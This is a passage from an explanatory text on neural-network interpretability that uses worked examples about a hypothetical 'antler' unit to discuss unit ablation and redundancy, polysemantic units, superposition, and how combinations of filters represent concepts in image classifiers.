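This applies to "antler" too, even though it is not a category, because the selectivity measure hardly distinguishes a unit for one category from a unit for a property that a few categories share. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 5 on each of ten horned animals and 0 on the other 990 categories. Its mean activation outside its top category is 45/999, or about 0.045, so its selectivity is 4.955/5.045, or about 0.98. A penalty on selectivity would apply to this unit almost as strongly as to one that responded only to impalas.

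### When many units carry the same concept

Suppose a network has 12 units that respond to aeroplanes, and each adds 1 point to the score for "hangar". On one photograph, "hangar" scores 14 points and the runner-up, "garage", scores 9.

| Aeroplane units removed | "Hangar" | "Garage" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 9 | Hangar |
| 1 | 13 | 9 | Hangar |
| 4 | 10 | 9 | Hangar |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | Garage |
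| 12 | 2 | 9 | Garage |

Removing all 12 units together makes the network get the photograph wrong, but removing them one at a time, putting each back before removing the next, doesn't change its accuracy. Someone who ran only the second test might conclude that the network doesn't use any of the 12. Recording the score for "hangar" as well as the answer would help, because each removal lowers that score by one point even when the answer stays the same.

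Real networks have this kind of overlap. The GoogLeNet layer described earlier had 25 units that matched "bus". Bau and colleagues also found overlap in a network that generates pictures of kitchens. One unit was active for most large windows, but the network sometimes drew a large window while that unit was inactive, so other units could presumably produce one too. Dropout, a common method that switches off random units during training, encourages such backups. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by copying information into several units. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to a convolutional layer, the worst damage from removing any single unit became much smaller, and fewer units matched a labelled concept.

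Redundancy also weakens the sceptical case. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, argue that cutting the neuron that supposedly represents wings in a bird classifier changes the classifier's predictions only marginally or not at all, and take this as a sign that the neuron doesn't share the concept's causal role. The bed and waterfall examples show that removing a unit doesn't always have so little effect. Where it does, other units for the same concept may make up for the loss. A language-model study, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), found that removing a single readable unit had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, and attributed this to "redundancy, not irrelevance". It recommends removing a whole direction instead, which removes the feature from every unit that carries it.

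Explaining a small effect by redundancy, however, means giving up the claim that one unit stands for the concept. If 12 units together represent aeroplanes, the network uses the concept, but none of the 12 is *the* aeroplane unit.

Removing units in groups is the most direct way to detect redundancy. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given category. Accuracy on that category fell by about 28% after five units and more than 40% after ten, while removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study by Amjad and colleagues in which removing units individually made selectivity look unimportant, but removing them cumulatively made it look beneficial.

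A more systematic method is Neuron Shapley, which the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits to Ghorbani and Zou. It accounts for interactions between units by scoring each unit with its Shapley value, the average effect of removing it over all possible orders of removal. Suppose units A and B can each fully replace the other, so removing either one alone doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 40 points. In half of all orders, A is removed after B, and removing A then lowers accuracy by 40 points. In the other half, removing A has no effect, so its score is 20. B also scores 20 by the same reasoning, whereas ordinary ablation would give both units a score of zero.

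A large drop in accuracy can also mislead. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit that responds to trade signs on a white background. Removing it lowered accuracy on "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". A researcher who suspected it was an ambulance unit and checked only ambulances would have found a large drop that seemed to confirm the guess. The test should therefore measure accuracy on every other category as well.

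### A test for an antler unit

A decisive test of d244 would have two parts. The first part changes the picture and watches the unit. Starting with a photograph of a stag, a researcher edits out the antlers and leaves everything else alone, then does the reverse with a doe. Further edits change the things that tend to accompany antlers. The three main suspects predict different results:

| Edit | Antler unit | Thick-neck unit | Forking-shape unit |
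|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a stag's antlers | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Add antlers to a doe | Rises | No change | Rises |
| Thicken a doe's neck | No change | Rises | No change |
| Put bare branches behind a doe | No change | No change | Rises |

The second part changes the unit's activation while keeping the picture the same. The researcher sets the activation to zero on photographs with antlers and to a high value on photographs without them, then measures how the category scores change. ImageNet has no deer category, so the researcher would have to use the scores for horned animals such as the impala instead, and the first part would need to include horns as well.

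The result can depend on the value at which a unit is fixed. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. A unit's average may be a value that it never takes on a real image. For example, if a unit has an activation of 5 on the 4% of images with antlers and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.2. For the high setting, the unit's typical value on antlered animals is a better choice than its maximum, which might push the network into a state that no photograph produces.

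The result may also depend on the rest of the picture. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units high at different places in the images of a network that generates pictures of churches. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or sky. If setting d244 high had no effect on a photograph of a teapot, that would be only weak evidence against the unit, and a photograph of a doe would be a fairer test.

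The two parts can be combined to measure how much of the effect of antlers passes through the unit. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, introduced a suitable measure for regions of an image, and it works equally well for a unit:

$$W=\frac{s(x)-s_{\text{swap}}}{s(x)-s(x')}$$

Here $s(x)$ is a category's score for the original picture, and $s(x')$ is its score after the edit. $s_{\text{swap}}$ is its score when the network processes the original picture with the unit's activation copied from the edited one. A value of 1 means changing this unit alone has the same effect on the score as removing the antlers, and 0 means changing it has no effect.

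For a unit like d244 the calculation is easy, because only one weighted sum separates it from the scores. If editing out an impala's horns lowers the unit's activation by $\Delta a_{244}$, then:

$$W=\frac{w_{c,244}\,\Delta a_{244}}{\sum_k w_{c,k}\,\Delta a_k}$$

Suppose the edit lowers the impala score by 4 points and the unit's activation by 2.5, from 3.0 to 0.5. If the unit's weight for "impala" is 0.4, the unit accounts for 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 of the 4 points, so $W$ is 25%. The unit would have a real role, but three quarters of the effect would pass through other units.

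### Recent experiments on vision units

Image editors can now automate much of the first part. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) used a language model and an image generator to name units in the final pooled layer of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. An image editor then removed the named object from photographs that strongly activated the unit. When it removed a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another, the activations of the "volcano" and "steam train" units fell nearly to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of the "barometer" unit.

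Other edits failed because the editor left part of the object behind or changed something unrelated, and Zaigrajew and colleagues say that a person still has to check the results. Some edited images also had a different resolution, which could lower the activation by itself. The researchers chose the photographs for their high activations, so almost any change to them is more likely to lower the activation than to raise it. Removing a different object of about the same size from each picture would show how much of the drop this explains.

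*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent experiment on the second part. It studies the contribution of each channel in a ResNet-50, meaning the channel's effect on the network's top score. In the simplest version, the contribution is the channel's activation multiplied by how strongly the score responds to a small change in that activation. For a unit in the last layer before the scores, this equals $w_{c,k}\,a_k$.

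Across 50,000 ImageNet photographs, contributions to the network's answer were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, at every layer examined. Many channels are therefore active on an image but contribute little to the answer. Some highly active channels lower the top score, which can't be detected from their activations.

Melander and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together. For the category "black widow", they took the two groups most closely linked to it and removed 2% of the channels. Accuracy on black widows dropped sharply, while other categories were largely unaffected. When they instead kept only the channels linked to black widows, the network could still recognise black widows but little else. Across all 1,000 categories, choosing channels by their contributions worked better than choosing them by their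 activations, and fewer channels had to be removed to destroy accuracy on a category. The groups also matched the categories better than single channels did, so the results are good evidence that a small group of units can stand for a concept, but weaker evidence that a single unit can.

Wang and Lu come closest to combining the two parts, though they changed regions of the network's feature maps instead of single units. They compared pictures with and without a cue, such as the water behind a bird. At each layer in turn, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the picture without the cue. This undid much of the cue's effect on the network's answer in early layers but often very little in later ones, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the image. The effect of antlers may also have spread well beyond the stag's head by the last convolutional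 layer, so a researcher testing d244 should replace its whole feature map, not only the part that lines up with the antlers.

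## Why does one unit respond to unrelated things?

Every test so far has compared a unit with one proposed concept. But some units, called *polysemantic*, match two or more concepts that have nothing obvious in common, so any single name leaves out part of what they do. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The images they synthesised for the unit contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that the unit isn't responding to a shared feature, such as a slight resemblance between cats' eyes and headlights. Because synthesised images can mislead, testing the unit on photographs of headlights alone would be a useful further check.

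Polysemantic units make a network much harder to trace. If a unit with five meanings feeds into another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them has to cover 25 possible connections between concepts.

### Mixed units in ResNet-50

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, searched for mixed units among the 2,048 that feed the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the 100 images that activated it most and cropped each image to the part that activated the unit. They used CLIP to sort the crops into two groups, then compared the distances between the groups with the distances within them. If a unit has two unrelated meanings, its crops should form two tight, well-separated groups.

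One unit's crops showed both lipstick and wild boar. Another's showed printed letters and orcas, and a third's showed badgers and the ketchup and mustard on a hot dog. Other units looked pure, including one for chains and one for seashores. Dreyer and colleagues judged most units to be fairly pure and a few hundred to be more mixed. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other reports of mixed units in vision networks, from 2016 and 2020.

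The figure of "a few hundred" mixed units may be too low. Dreyer and colleagues also show five randomly chosen units and call three of them polysemantic. If 500 of the 2,048 units were mixed, a random sample of five would include three or more mixed units only about 10% of the time. Five units are too few to settle the count, which also depends on how different two groups must be before a unit counts as mixed. The method also uses only the top 100 images, so it would miss a second meaning that appears only at lower activations, such as dogs in the "snow and skiing" channel described earlier.

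### Are single units special at all?

If many units are mixed, perhaps there is no reason to examine single units in the first place. A layer with 512 units has endless other directions, and any of them might be just as meaningful. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested this by finding the images with the highest values of a weighted sum:

$$x'=\arg\max_x\ \langle \phi(x), v\rangle$$

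Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations on image $x$, and $v$ is a list of weights. One experiment compared single units with directions that had random weights on every unit.

In a network that read handwritten digits, the top images for single units had something in common, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom, and so did the top images for random directions. The same thing happened with photographs in AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and concluded that the units are no better than random directions for finding out what a layer represents.

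In their longer study of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison using a score. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced them with 256 new axes, each a weighted sum of all the units. The weights were random, except that the axes had to stay at right angles to each other. This rotates the layer's axes without losing information, because the next layer can reverse the rotation and produce exactly the same answers.

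Network Dissection matched 80% fewer different concepts to the new axes than to the original ones. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The number also fell in networks trained on ImageNet or on a larger set of scenes. The rotation hardly affected accuracy. After the layers above were retrained, a network reached 51.7% with the rotated axes and 51.9% with the original ones.

The two results are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the top images, while Zhou and colleagues scored the whole collection. For example, the top images for one rotated axis consistently showed heads, but that axis's IoU with "head" over all the images was lower than that of the best single unit.

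A random direction should have top images that look alike, because images with the highest values of the same weighted sum probably have many activations in common, and a trained network usually gives similar activations to similar-looking pictures. Lower in the ranking, though, the direction responds slightly to many different things. With 256 units, the typical weight of any one unit on a rotated axis is about 1/16. A unit that rises by 16 when antlers are present raises a typical new axis by only about 1, and the other 255 units add their own contributions. Szegedy and colleagues were right that consistent top images don't make a unit special, but the rotation test shows that units do differ from random directions in a way that can't be seen in the top images.

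The ReLU is a likely reason that concepts line up with units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that because the ReLU acts on each unit separately, training favours this alignment. In a layer without such a step, any rotation of the axes would work equally well. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer matches between units and concepts when they added batch normalisation, a rescaling step, to AlexNet. They suspect it lets the axes rotate more easily during training. It doesn't prevent matches, though, since ResNets use it and had the most matched concepts in the comparison of network designs.

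Single units beat random directions, but other directions can do better. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped images with similar activations in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and used the centre of each group as a direction. The top five images for these directions resembled each other more than the top five for single units did, according to an automatic similarity score.

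Grouping similar images already favours these directions on that score. However, a program that predicted which of two new images would activate a direction or unit more was also more accurate for these directions than for single units, even when the images were less extreme. The advantage was largest when the program compared only colours and smaller when it compared image categories, so this is weak evidence about something as complex as an antler.

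### Two concepts in two units

A layer can have room for every concept and still have no pure units. Suppose that two units respond to antlers and candelabras as follows:

$$u=\text{antler}+0.8\,\text{candelabra},\qquad v=\text{antler}-\text{candelabra}$$

Each unit depends on both concepts, but $u+0.8v=1.8\,\text{antler}$, because the candelabra terms cancel, and $u-v=1.8\,\text{candelabra}$. The next layer can therefore recover both concepts exactly by taking weighted sums.

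| Picture | $u$ | $v$ | $u+0.8v$ | $u+0.8v$ if a ReLU clips $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antler | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Candelabra | 0.8 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the layer sets negative values to zero, as in the last column, a candelabra gives a false reading of 0.8, but any cut-off between 0.8 and 1.8 still separates the pictures correctly.

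Like the setter unit described earlier, $v$ would look pure if judged by its top images, because candelabras only lower its activation. But $v$ is zero when antlers appear next to a candelabra, so its recall is imperfect. And setting $v$ to zero to remove "antler" from the network would leave all the antler information in $u$.

### Three concepts in two units

*Superposition* is the storage of more concepts than a layer has units. It works by giving the concepts overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give an example with three concepts and two units. Each concept $i$ has a strength $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$, which says how much it adds to each unit. The layer's activations $h$ and the reading $\hat f_i$ for each concept are:

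$$h=\sum_i f_i\,w_i,\qquad \hat f_i=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h)$$

In a plane with two units as its axes, three directions can each be 120 degrees from the other two. Suppose "antler" points to (0.87, 0.5), "teapot" to (−0.87, 0.5) and "lighthouse" to (0, −1).

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | "Antler" reading | "Teapot" reading | "Lighthouse" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antler | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
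| Teapot | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lighthouse | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antler and teapot | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an antler appears alone, the sums for "teapot" and "lighthouse" are both −0.5, and the ReLU sets both to zero, so the readings are exactly right. When two concepts appear together, each lowers the other's reading by half. When all three appear, their contributions cancel, so no method of reading the two units could tell that picture from an empty one.

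Unit 2 responds equally to antlers and teapots, so a researcher would find it polysemantic. It responds to both only because three directions can't each have their own axis with only two available, not because antlers and teapots share a hidden property.

Larger layers can store extra concepts with much less overlap. If two directions at right angles have an overlap of 0 and identical ones have an overlap of 1, then for $d$ concepts in $m$ units at least one pair must overlap by:

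$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

For three concepts in two units, this is 0.5. For 1,000 concepts in 512 units, it is only about 0.03.

### Why rare concepts can share cheaply

When concepts share a unit, errors arise mainly when the concepts appear together, which rare concepts seldom do. Shi and colleagues show this with a unit whose value rises for one concept and falls for another. A ReLU on the value recovers the first concept, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. Both readings are correct unless the two concepts appear together, because their effects then cancel.

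Suppose antlers and teapots each appear independently in 200 of 10,000 photographs. A unit that represented only antlers would miss all 200 teapots. A unit shared by both concepts would fail only on the roughly four photographs that contain both, missing two objects in each, for a total of about eight errors. In general, if each concept appears with probability $p$, the error rate is $p$ without sharing and $2p^2$ with it, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half. Sharing works less well for concepts that tend to appear together, such as antlers and bare trees.

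The ReLU is essential to this because a readout that uses only weighted sums can explain at most half of the variation in each of the two concepts, however rare they are. ResNet-18's last layer has no ReLU after it, but this may not matter much. If an antelope's horns push the "teapot" score below zero, the network is less likely to give a wrong answer.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five artificial concepts into two numbers and then reconstruct them. The training penalized mistakes on some concepts more heavily than mistakes on others. When all five concepts were usually present, the network stored only the two with the heaviest penalties. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

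In related tests, each concept was either left out, represented in dimensions shared with other concepts, or given its own dimension. The changes between these states were abrupt, and more important concepts were more likely to have their own dimension. "Floppy ear" is therefore a better candidate for a pure unit than "antler", because it helps to distinguish many of ImageNet's dog breeds, while ImageNet has no deer category. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks, where nobody has listed the concepts in advance.

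The best evidence from a real image classifier comes from InceptionV1. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car information over several units that mostly detect dogs, and has no pure car unit. The network could evidently separate cars from dogs, because it had done so one layer earlier. Olah and colleagues think that sharing saves units for more important tasks, and that it works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

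### Could mixing be an accident?

Lecomte and colleagues have a rival explanation, which is that units can become polysemantic by accident. As *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises it, this can happen even when the layer has enough units for every concept, and the units can stay that way although the network's performance doesn't require it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that they traced these accidents to noise in the units or to a training penalty that favours sparse activity.

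One unit could come to respond to unrelated things by chance. Training starts from random weights, so each concept will happen to affect some unit more than the others. Suppose training strengthens that initial match. With 100 concepts and 512 units, there are 4,950 pairs of concepts, and each pair has a one-in-512 chance of sharing a unit. We would expect about ten such pairs, even with five times as many units as concepts.

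The two explanations are hard to tell apart in a real network, because a polysemantic unit looks much the same whichever one produced it, and both could easily operate at once. Superposition predicts no mixing when every concept could have its own unit, but this is hard to test because nobody knows how many concepts ResNet-18 represents. Widening the layer doesn't settle the question either, because extra units reduce crowding and also make accidental matches less likely. Some evidence that crowding matters comes from a study of small image networks by Hollard and colleagues, described in *Spectral Superposition*, in which designs that pass information through narrow layers made concepts overlap more.

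### Do units become purer in larger networks?

People found units in large networks no easier to interpret than those in GoogLeNet, though one might expect larger networks to have purer units if crowding causes mixing. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason: some units become purer as networks grow, but most do not.

They looked for units that recur in separately trained networks. Two units counted as a match if, across the same set of images, each had a higher correlation with the other than with any other unit in the other's network. The vision networks ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion weights. The number of matched units grew with the total number of units $x$ according to a power law:

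$$\text{matched units}=c\,x^{\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7, so a network with ten times as many units would have only about three to five times as many matched units. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues showed the AI model GPT-5.4 the top 20 images for each of a sample of units and asked whether they reflected a single visual feature. As networks grew, the share of matched units that passed this test rose, while the share of unmatched units that passed fell. Their explanation, which resembles the one from the small artificial networks, is that extra capacity goes first to the most important concepts. The units for those concepts become cleaner, while units for a growing number of less important concepts remain mixed. Unmatched units make up a growing majority, so an average over all units could stay flat even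 as the matched units improve.

These results come from transformers trained by methods other than classifying photographs, so they may not hold for a larger ResNet. Judging units by their top 20 images also tests precision but not recall. Still, the results suggest a way to check d244. If several separately trained networks each have a unit whose responses closely match d244's, then d244 is less likely to be an accidental mixture, because accidental mixtures should differ between networks.

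### When should a unit be pure?

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) assumes that a few hidden properties determine each image, and analyzes mathematically how the best possible classifier would use them. The result depends on how the number of units compares with the number of independent combinations of properties that matter for the labels.

With too few units, the best activations are generally a nonlinear scramble of the properties. With enough units, the part of the activations that the classifier uses is a weighted sum of the properties, so mixed units are the normal result. To prove that each unit matches exactly one property, Zhou and Klindt need several further conditions:

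- There are exactly as many units as properties.
- The properties and the activations are never negative.
- The activations have a fixed amount of variation, and training keeps them as small as it can.
- The label comes first and determines the properties, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then draws it.

An example shows why it matters that activations are small and never negative. Suppose "antler" and "candelabra" vary independently, each with an average and variance of 1. Each of the three units below has a variance of 1, and its energy is the average of its squared activation.

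| Unit | Average | Energy | Can be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antler | 1 | 2 | No |
| 0.71 antler + 0.71 candelabra | 1.41 | 3 | No |
| 0.71 antler − 0.71 candelabra | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Adding the two concepts takes more energy than keeping them apart. Subtracting them takes less, but it produces negative activations, which violate the second condition. Of the options that remain, the pure unit takes the least energy.

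In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, units slowly came to match single properties when both the properties and the activations were non-negative. Without a ReLU on the activations, each unit kept responding to a mix of properties.

ResNet-18 meets some of these conditions, since its activations can't be negative and a common training penalty on large weights has a similar effect to limiting energy. But nothing makes the number of properties match its 512 units. The labels also seem to come last, because people label photographs that already exist. For that case, Zhou and Klindt prove only that the properties can be recovered from mixed units if few are present at once. Recovering them would take a method that separates mixed units. ResNet-18 may not have enough units for that result to apply. With 1,000 categories, up to 999 independent combinations could matter, which is more than ResNet-18's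 512 units but well under ResNet-50's 2,048.

So the theory neither predicts nor rules out a pure antler unit in ResNet-18. Zhou and Klindt acknowledge that their assumptions rarely hold exactly and that a true list of hidden properties may not exist. One consequence of the theory is that if a unit has captured a real property, other networks should have a similar unit. Zhou and Klindt tested this on four vision networks. In all 12 comparisons, units with higher interpretability scores tended to have closer counterparts, which fits the findings of Dravid and colleagues.

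### Does "unrelated" depend on the description?

Whether a unit that responds to cats and dogs counts as mixed depends on the available labels, since "mammal" covers both animals. Zhou and colleagues found a GoogLeNet unit that responds to horses and dogs. Such cases might suggest that every polysemantic unit responds to a single concept that nobody has named yet.

But if the broader name, "mammal", is right, the unit should also respond to squirrels and sheep. Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of cats or dogs, 500 of other mammals and 9,000 of other things. Two units are each active on 400 of the cat and dog photographs and on none of the 9,000 non-mammal photographs, but they respond differently to the other mammals.

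| Other mammals that activate the unit | IoU with "cat or dog" | IoU with "mammal" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 500 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 400 of 500 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

We can therefore use the data to tell which description fits better. For the lipstick and boar unit, the only description likely to fit is "lipstick or boar". With enough uses of "or", we could describe any unit perfectly, so a concept has to be something that people can name and agree on.

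That requirement can also make a unit look more mixed than it is. One of Dreyer and colleagues' ResNet-50 units responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP put the two in separate groups, but both contain triangles, and "triangular shape" seems to describe the unit well. Much the same units in the layer below activated it in both cases, which supports this description.

However, a unit that can be activated through different pathways may still have a single meaning. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate units, then combines them in one unit that responds to both, so "dog head" is a good name for that unit.

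Elhage and colleagues consider defining a feature without relying on human words, as any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It would separate "cat" from "cat or car" if larger networks consistently gave cats and cars separate units, but a researcher would need those larger networks to find out.

Antlers and candelabras may also be related, since both have arms that branch upwards. If d244 responded to both, it could be a mixture of two concepts or a pure unit for forking shapes. Testing it on pictures of coat racks, which also fork, would help to decide between these, though even a pure unit for forking shapes would not be an antler unit.

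## Why do complex and compositional concepts rarely fit one unit?

"Antler" is a fairly simple concept, because a small patch of a picture is enough to decide whether it applies. "Deer with antlers" is more complicated because it involves an object, one of its parts and the connection between them, and a unit can track one of these while missing the others. The antler task couldn't show this, because all 100 of its pictures had a deer in them.

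| Kind of concept | Example | A picture that should not count |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Antler | A bare branch |
| Object | Deer | A horse |
| Conjunction | Deer and antlers | A doe, with no antlers in sight |
| Relation | Antlers on the deer's head | A doe under a pair of antlers on a wall |
| Exclusion | Antlers but no branches | A stag in front of a bare tree |

In ordinary use, "deer with antlers" describes a relation in which the antlers belong to the deer. A doe standing under mounted antlers satisfies the conjunction of "deer" and "antlers", but people wouldn't call her a deer with antlers.

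### What one unit can compute

Suppose an earlier layer has one unit for deer and one for antlers, each with an activation of about 1 when its concept is present. A unit for the conjunction could then compute:

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{deer}+\text{antler}-1.5)$$

| Deer | Antler | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

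The unit responds as we want in the first three rows. In the last row, the evidence for a deer is unusually strong, perhaps because a doe fills the frame, and the unit responds exactly as it does to a stag. Changing the weights doesn't help. As long as "deer" has a positive weight, strong enough evidence for a deer will always make up for missing antlers, unless something earlier in the network limits the deer unit's activation.

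One extra unit solves the problem:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{deer}-\text{ReLU}(\text{deer}-\text{antler})\big)$$

This equals the smaller of the two inputs, so a deer value of 2 with no antlers gives 2 − 2 = 0. But the inner unit responds to deer *without* antlers, so a clean conjunction in one layer depends on a "doe" unit in the layer before.

The concept a unit appears to represent also depends on the cut-off for counting it as active. A unit that computes deer + antler has a value of 1 when only one is present and 2 when both are. It looks like a unit for "deer and antlers" with a cut-off of 1.5, and like one for "deer or antlers" with a cut-off of 0.5. Someone who saw only the top images would choose "deer and antlers".

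An exclusion, such as antlers without branches, needs a negative weight on the excluded feature, as in the encoded absences described earlier. ReLU(antler − branch) is 1 for antlers of strength 1 alone and 0 for antlers with equally strong branches. It has the same weakness as the conjunction, because antlers of strength 2 with branches of strength 1 also give 1.

### What averaging does to a relation

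Relations are harder because they depend on position. Suppose two of ResNet-18's final maps respond to deer heads and to antlers. In one photograph, a stag's head produces 4.9 at one position, and its antlers produce 4.9 at the position just above. In another, a doe's head produces 4.9 in the bottom left corner, and antlers on a wall produce 4.9 in the top right. Pooling averages each map over its 49 positions, which gives 0.1 for "head" and 0.1 for "antler" in both photographs. If the other 510 averages also match, no later calculation can distinguish the stag from the doe.

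Pooling preserves the spatial relation between head and antlers only if a convolutional layer has already combined their values. A 3-by-3 filter could add the head value at its centre to the antler value just above and subtract 5. The result is 4.8 at one position for the stag, which gives a pooled value of about 0.1. The doe's result is negative everywhere, and its pooled value is 0.

This takes a whole channel for a single relation. Twenty objects and twenty parts would make 400 possible pairs for "on" alone, and the layer has only 512 channels in total. The network needs far fewer channels if it represents objects and parts separately and combines them when a category requires it.

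### How much do combinations of filters improve on single ones?

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) were led by a similar counting argument to measure, in *Net2Vec*, how well combinations of filters represent concepts. They mostly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the labelled pictures in Broden. For each concept, they learned one weight per filter, in two ways.

To mark where a concept is, they first turned each filter's map into an on/off map, with the same 0.5% threshold as Network Dissection. They then added up the weights of the filters that were on at each position:

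$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the map of filter $k$, $T_k$ is its threshold, and the term in square brackets is 1 where the filter is on and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, and the method marks every position where that number is above one half, which happens when the sum is positive. Suppose "antler" had weights of 1 for a forking-shape filter, 1 for a fur filter and −1.5 for a bark filter. A position where only the fork and fur filters are on would have a sum of 2 and be marked. If only the fork and bark filters were on, the sum would be −0.5 and the position would not be marked.

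To decide whether a photograph contains the concept, they averaged each filter over the whole map and combined the averages using a separate set of weights. In both tasks, they learned the weights on one set of pictures and tested them on another. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
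|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Classifying the photograph | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

In networks trained on labelled photographs, combining filters raised the average IoU two- to fourfold. Even colours, which seem like the simplest concepts, improved up to fourfold. For individual concepts, Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for 'Net2Vec'* reports gains of up to 0.4 in IoU and 0.5 in classification accuracy.

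The exceptions are weak evidence for single filters. Most of the concepts that a single filter marked better than the combination had very few training pictures or covered less than about 1% of the image, and both make the weights hard to learn. Of the 133 concepts that the combination classified worse in layer 5, 103 had at most 20 training pictures. Antlers are often small enough to make the weights hard to learn too, so if learned weights failed to beat the best filter for "antler", we couldn't conclude that one filter was enough.

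Fong and Vedaldi calculated the IoU scores only on pictures that contain the concept, so a filter's score for "dog" doesn't fall if the filter also responds to cats in pictures without dogs. This limitation affects single filters and combinations alike, but it means the scores can't be compared directly with those from Network Dissection. The classification task does include pictures without the concept, and combinations usually did better than single filters there too.

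### Which concepts come close to needing one filter?

Fong and Vedaldi also repeated the tasks using only the most heavily weighted of layer 5's 256 filters. Marking worked best with about 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification stopped improving at around 50 filters for most kinds of concept, and for scenes it came close to its best with 15.

Fong and Vedaldi found that scores for "bird" and "cow" peaked with a few filters, while scores for "airplane" and "sofa" kept improving with more. Scores for "bottle" and "chair" were highest with one filter but were poor with any number. When extra filters lower a score, the cause is probably overfitting, because the method could always give an unhelpful filter a weight of zero. So the best evidence that one filter can be nearly enough comes from a few animals, and even those concepts usually needed more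 than one filter.

Even the best single filter for a concept can represent it poorly. The best filter for "train" was filter 96, but the first picture of a train came 27th in its ranking. Most of the top pictures for the learned combination of filters looked like trains, although they included some buses and a washing machine. For both "dog" and "train", the best filter also missed the object completely in many pictures that contained one, often because no activation passed the threshold.

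### How concepts share filters

The last convolutional layer has 256 filters for 682 outlined concepts, so some sharing is unavoidable. But counting how often a filter is the best match for a concept exaggerates the sharing, because even the best filter may match the concept poorly. In the first layer, unit 19 was the best of 64 filters for 25 concepts, with scores ranging from 0.25 for "aquarium" down to 0.0000 for "wave".

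Fong and Vedaldi therefore also looked for filters with an IoU above 0.15 for several concepts, on both the training and the test pictures. In layer 5, they found 13:

| Filter | Concepts and IoU | Possible shared property |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | Sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 | Torso of a farm animal |
| 15 | Polka-dotted 0.47, honeycombed 0.42, chequered 0.32 | Repeating pattern |
| 248 | Labyrinth 0.28, bicycle 0.18, paisley 0.15 | Swirls and circles |

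The first and last interpretations are theirs, and "repeating pattern" is a guess based on the names. In each case, the filter seems to track something simpler than the concepts it helps represent. A horse would then be represented by a torso filter together with filters for the head, legs and mane, and the same torso filter would also help represent sheep.

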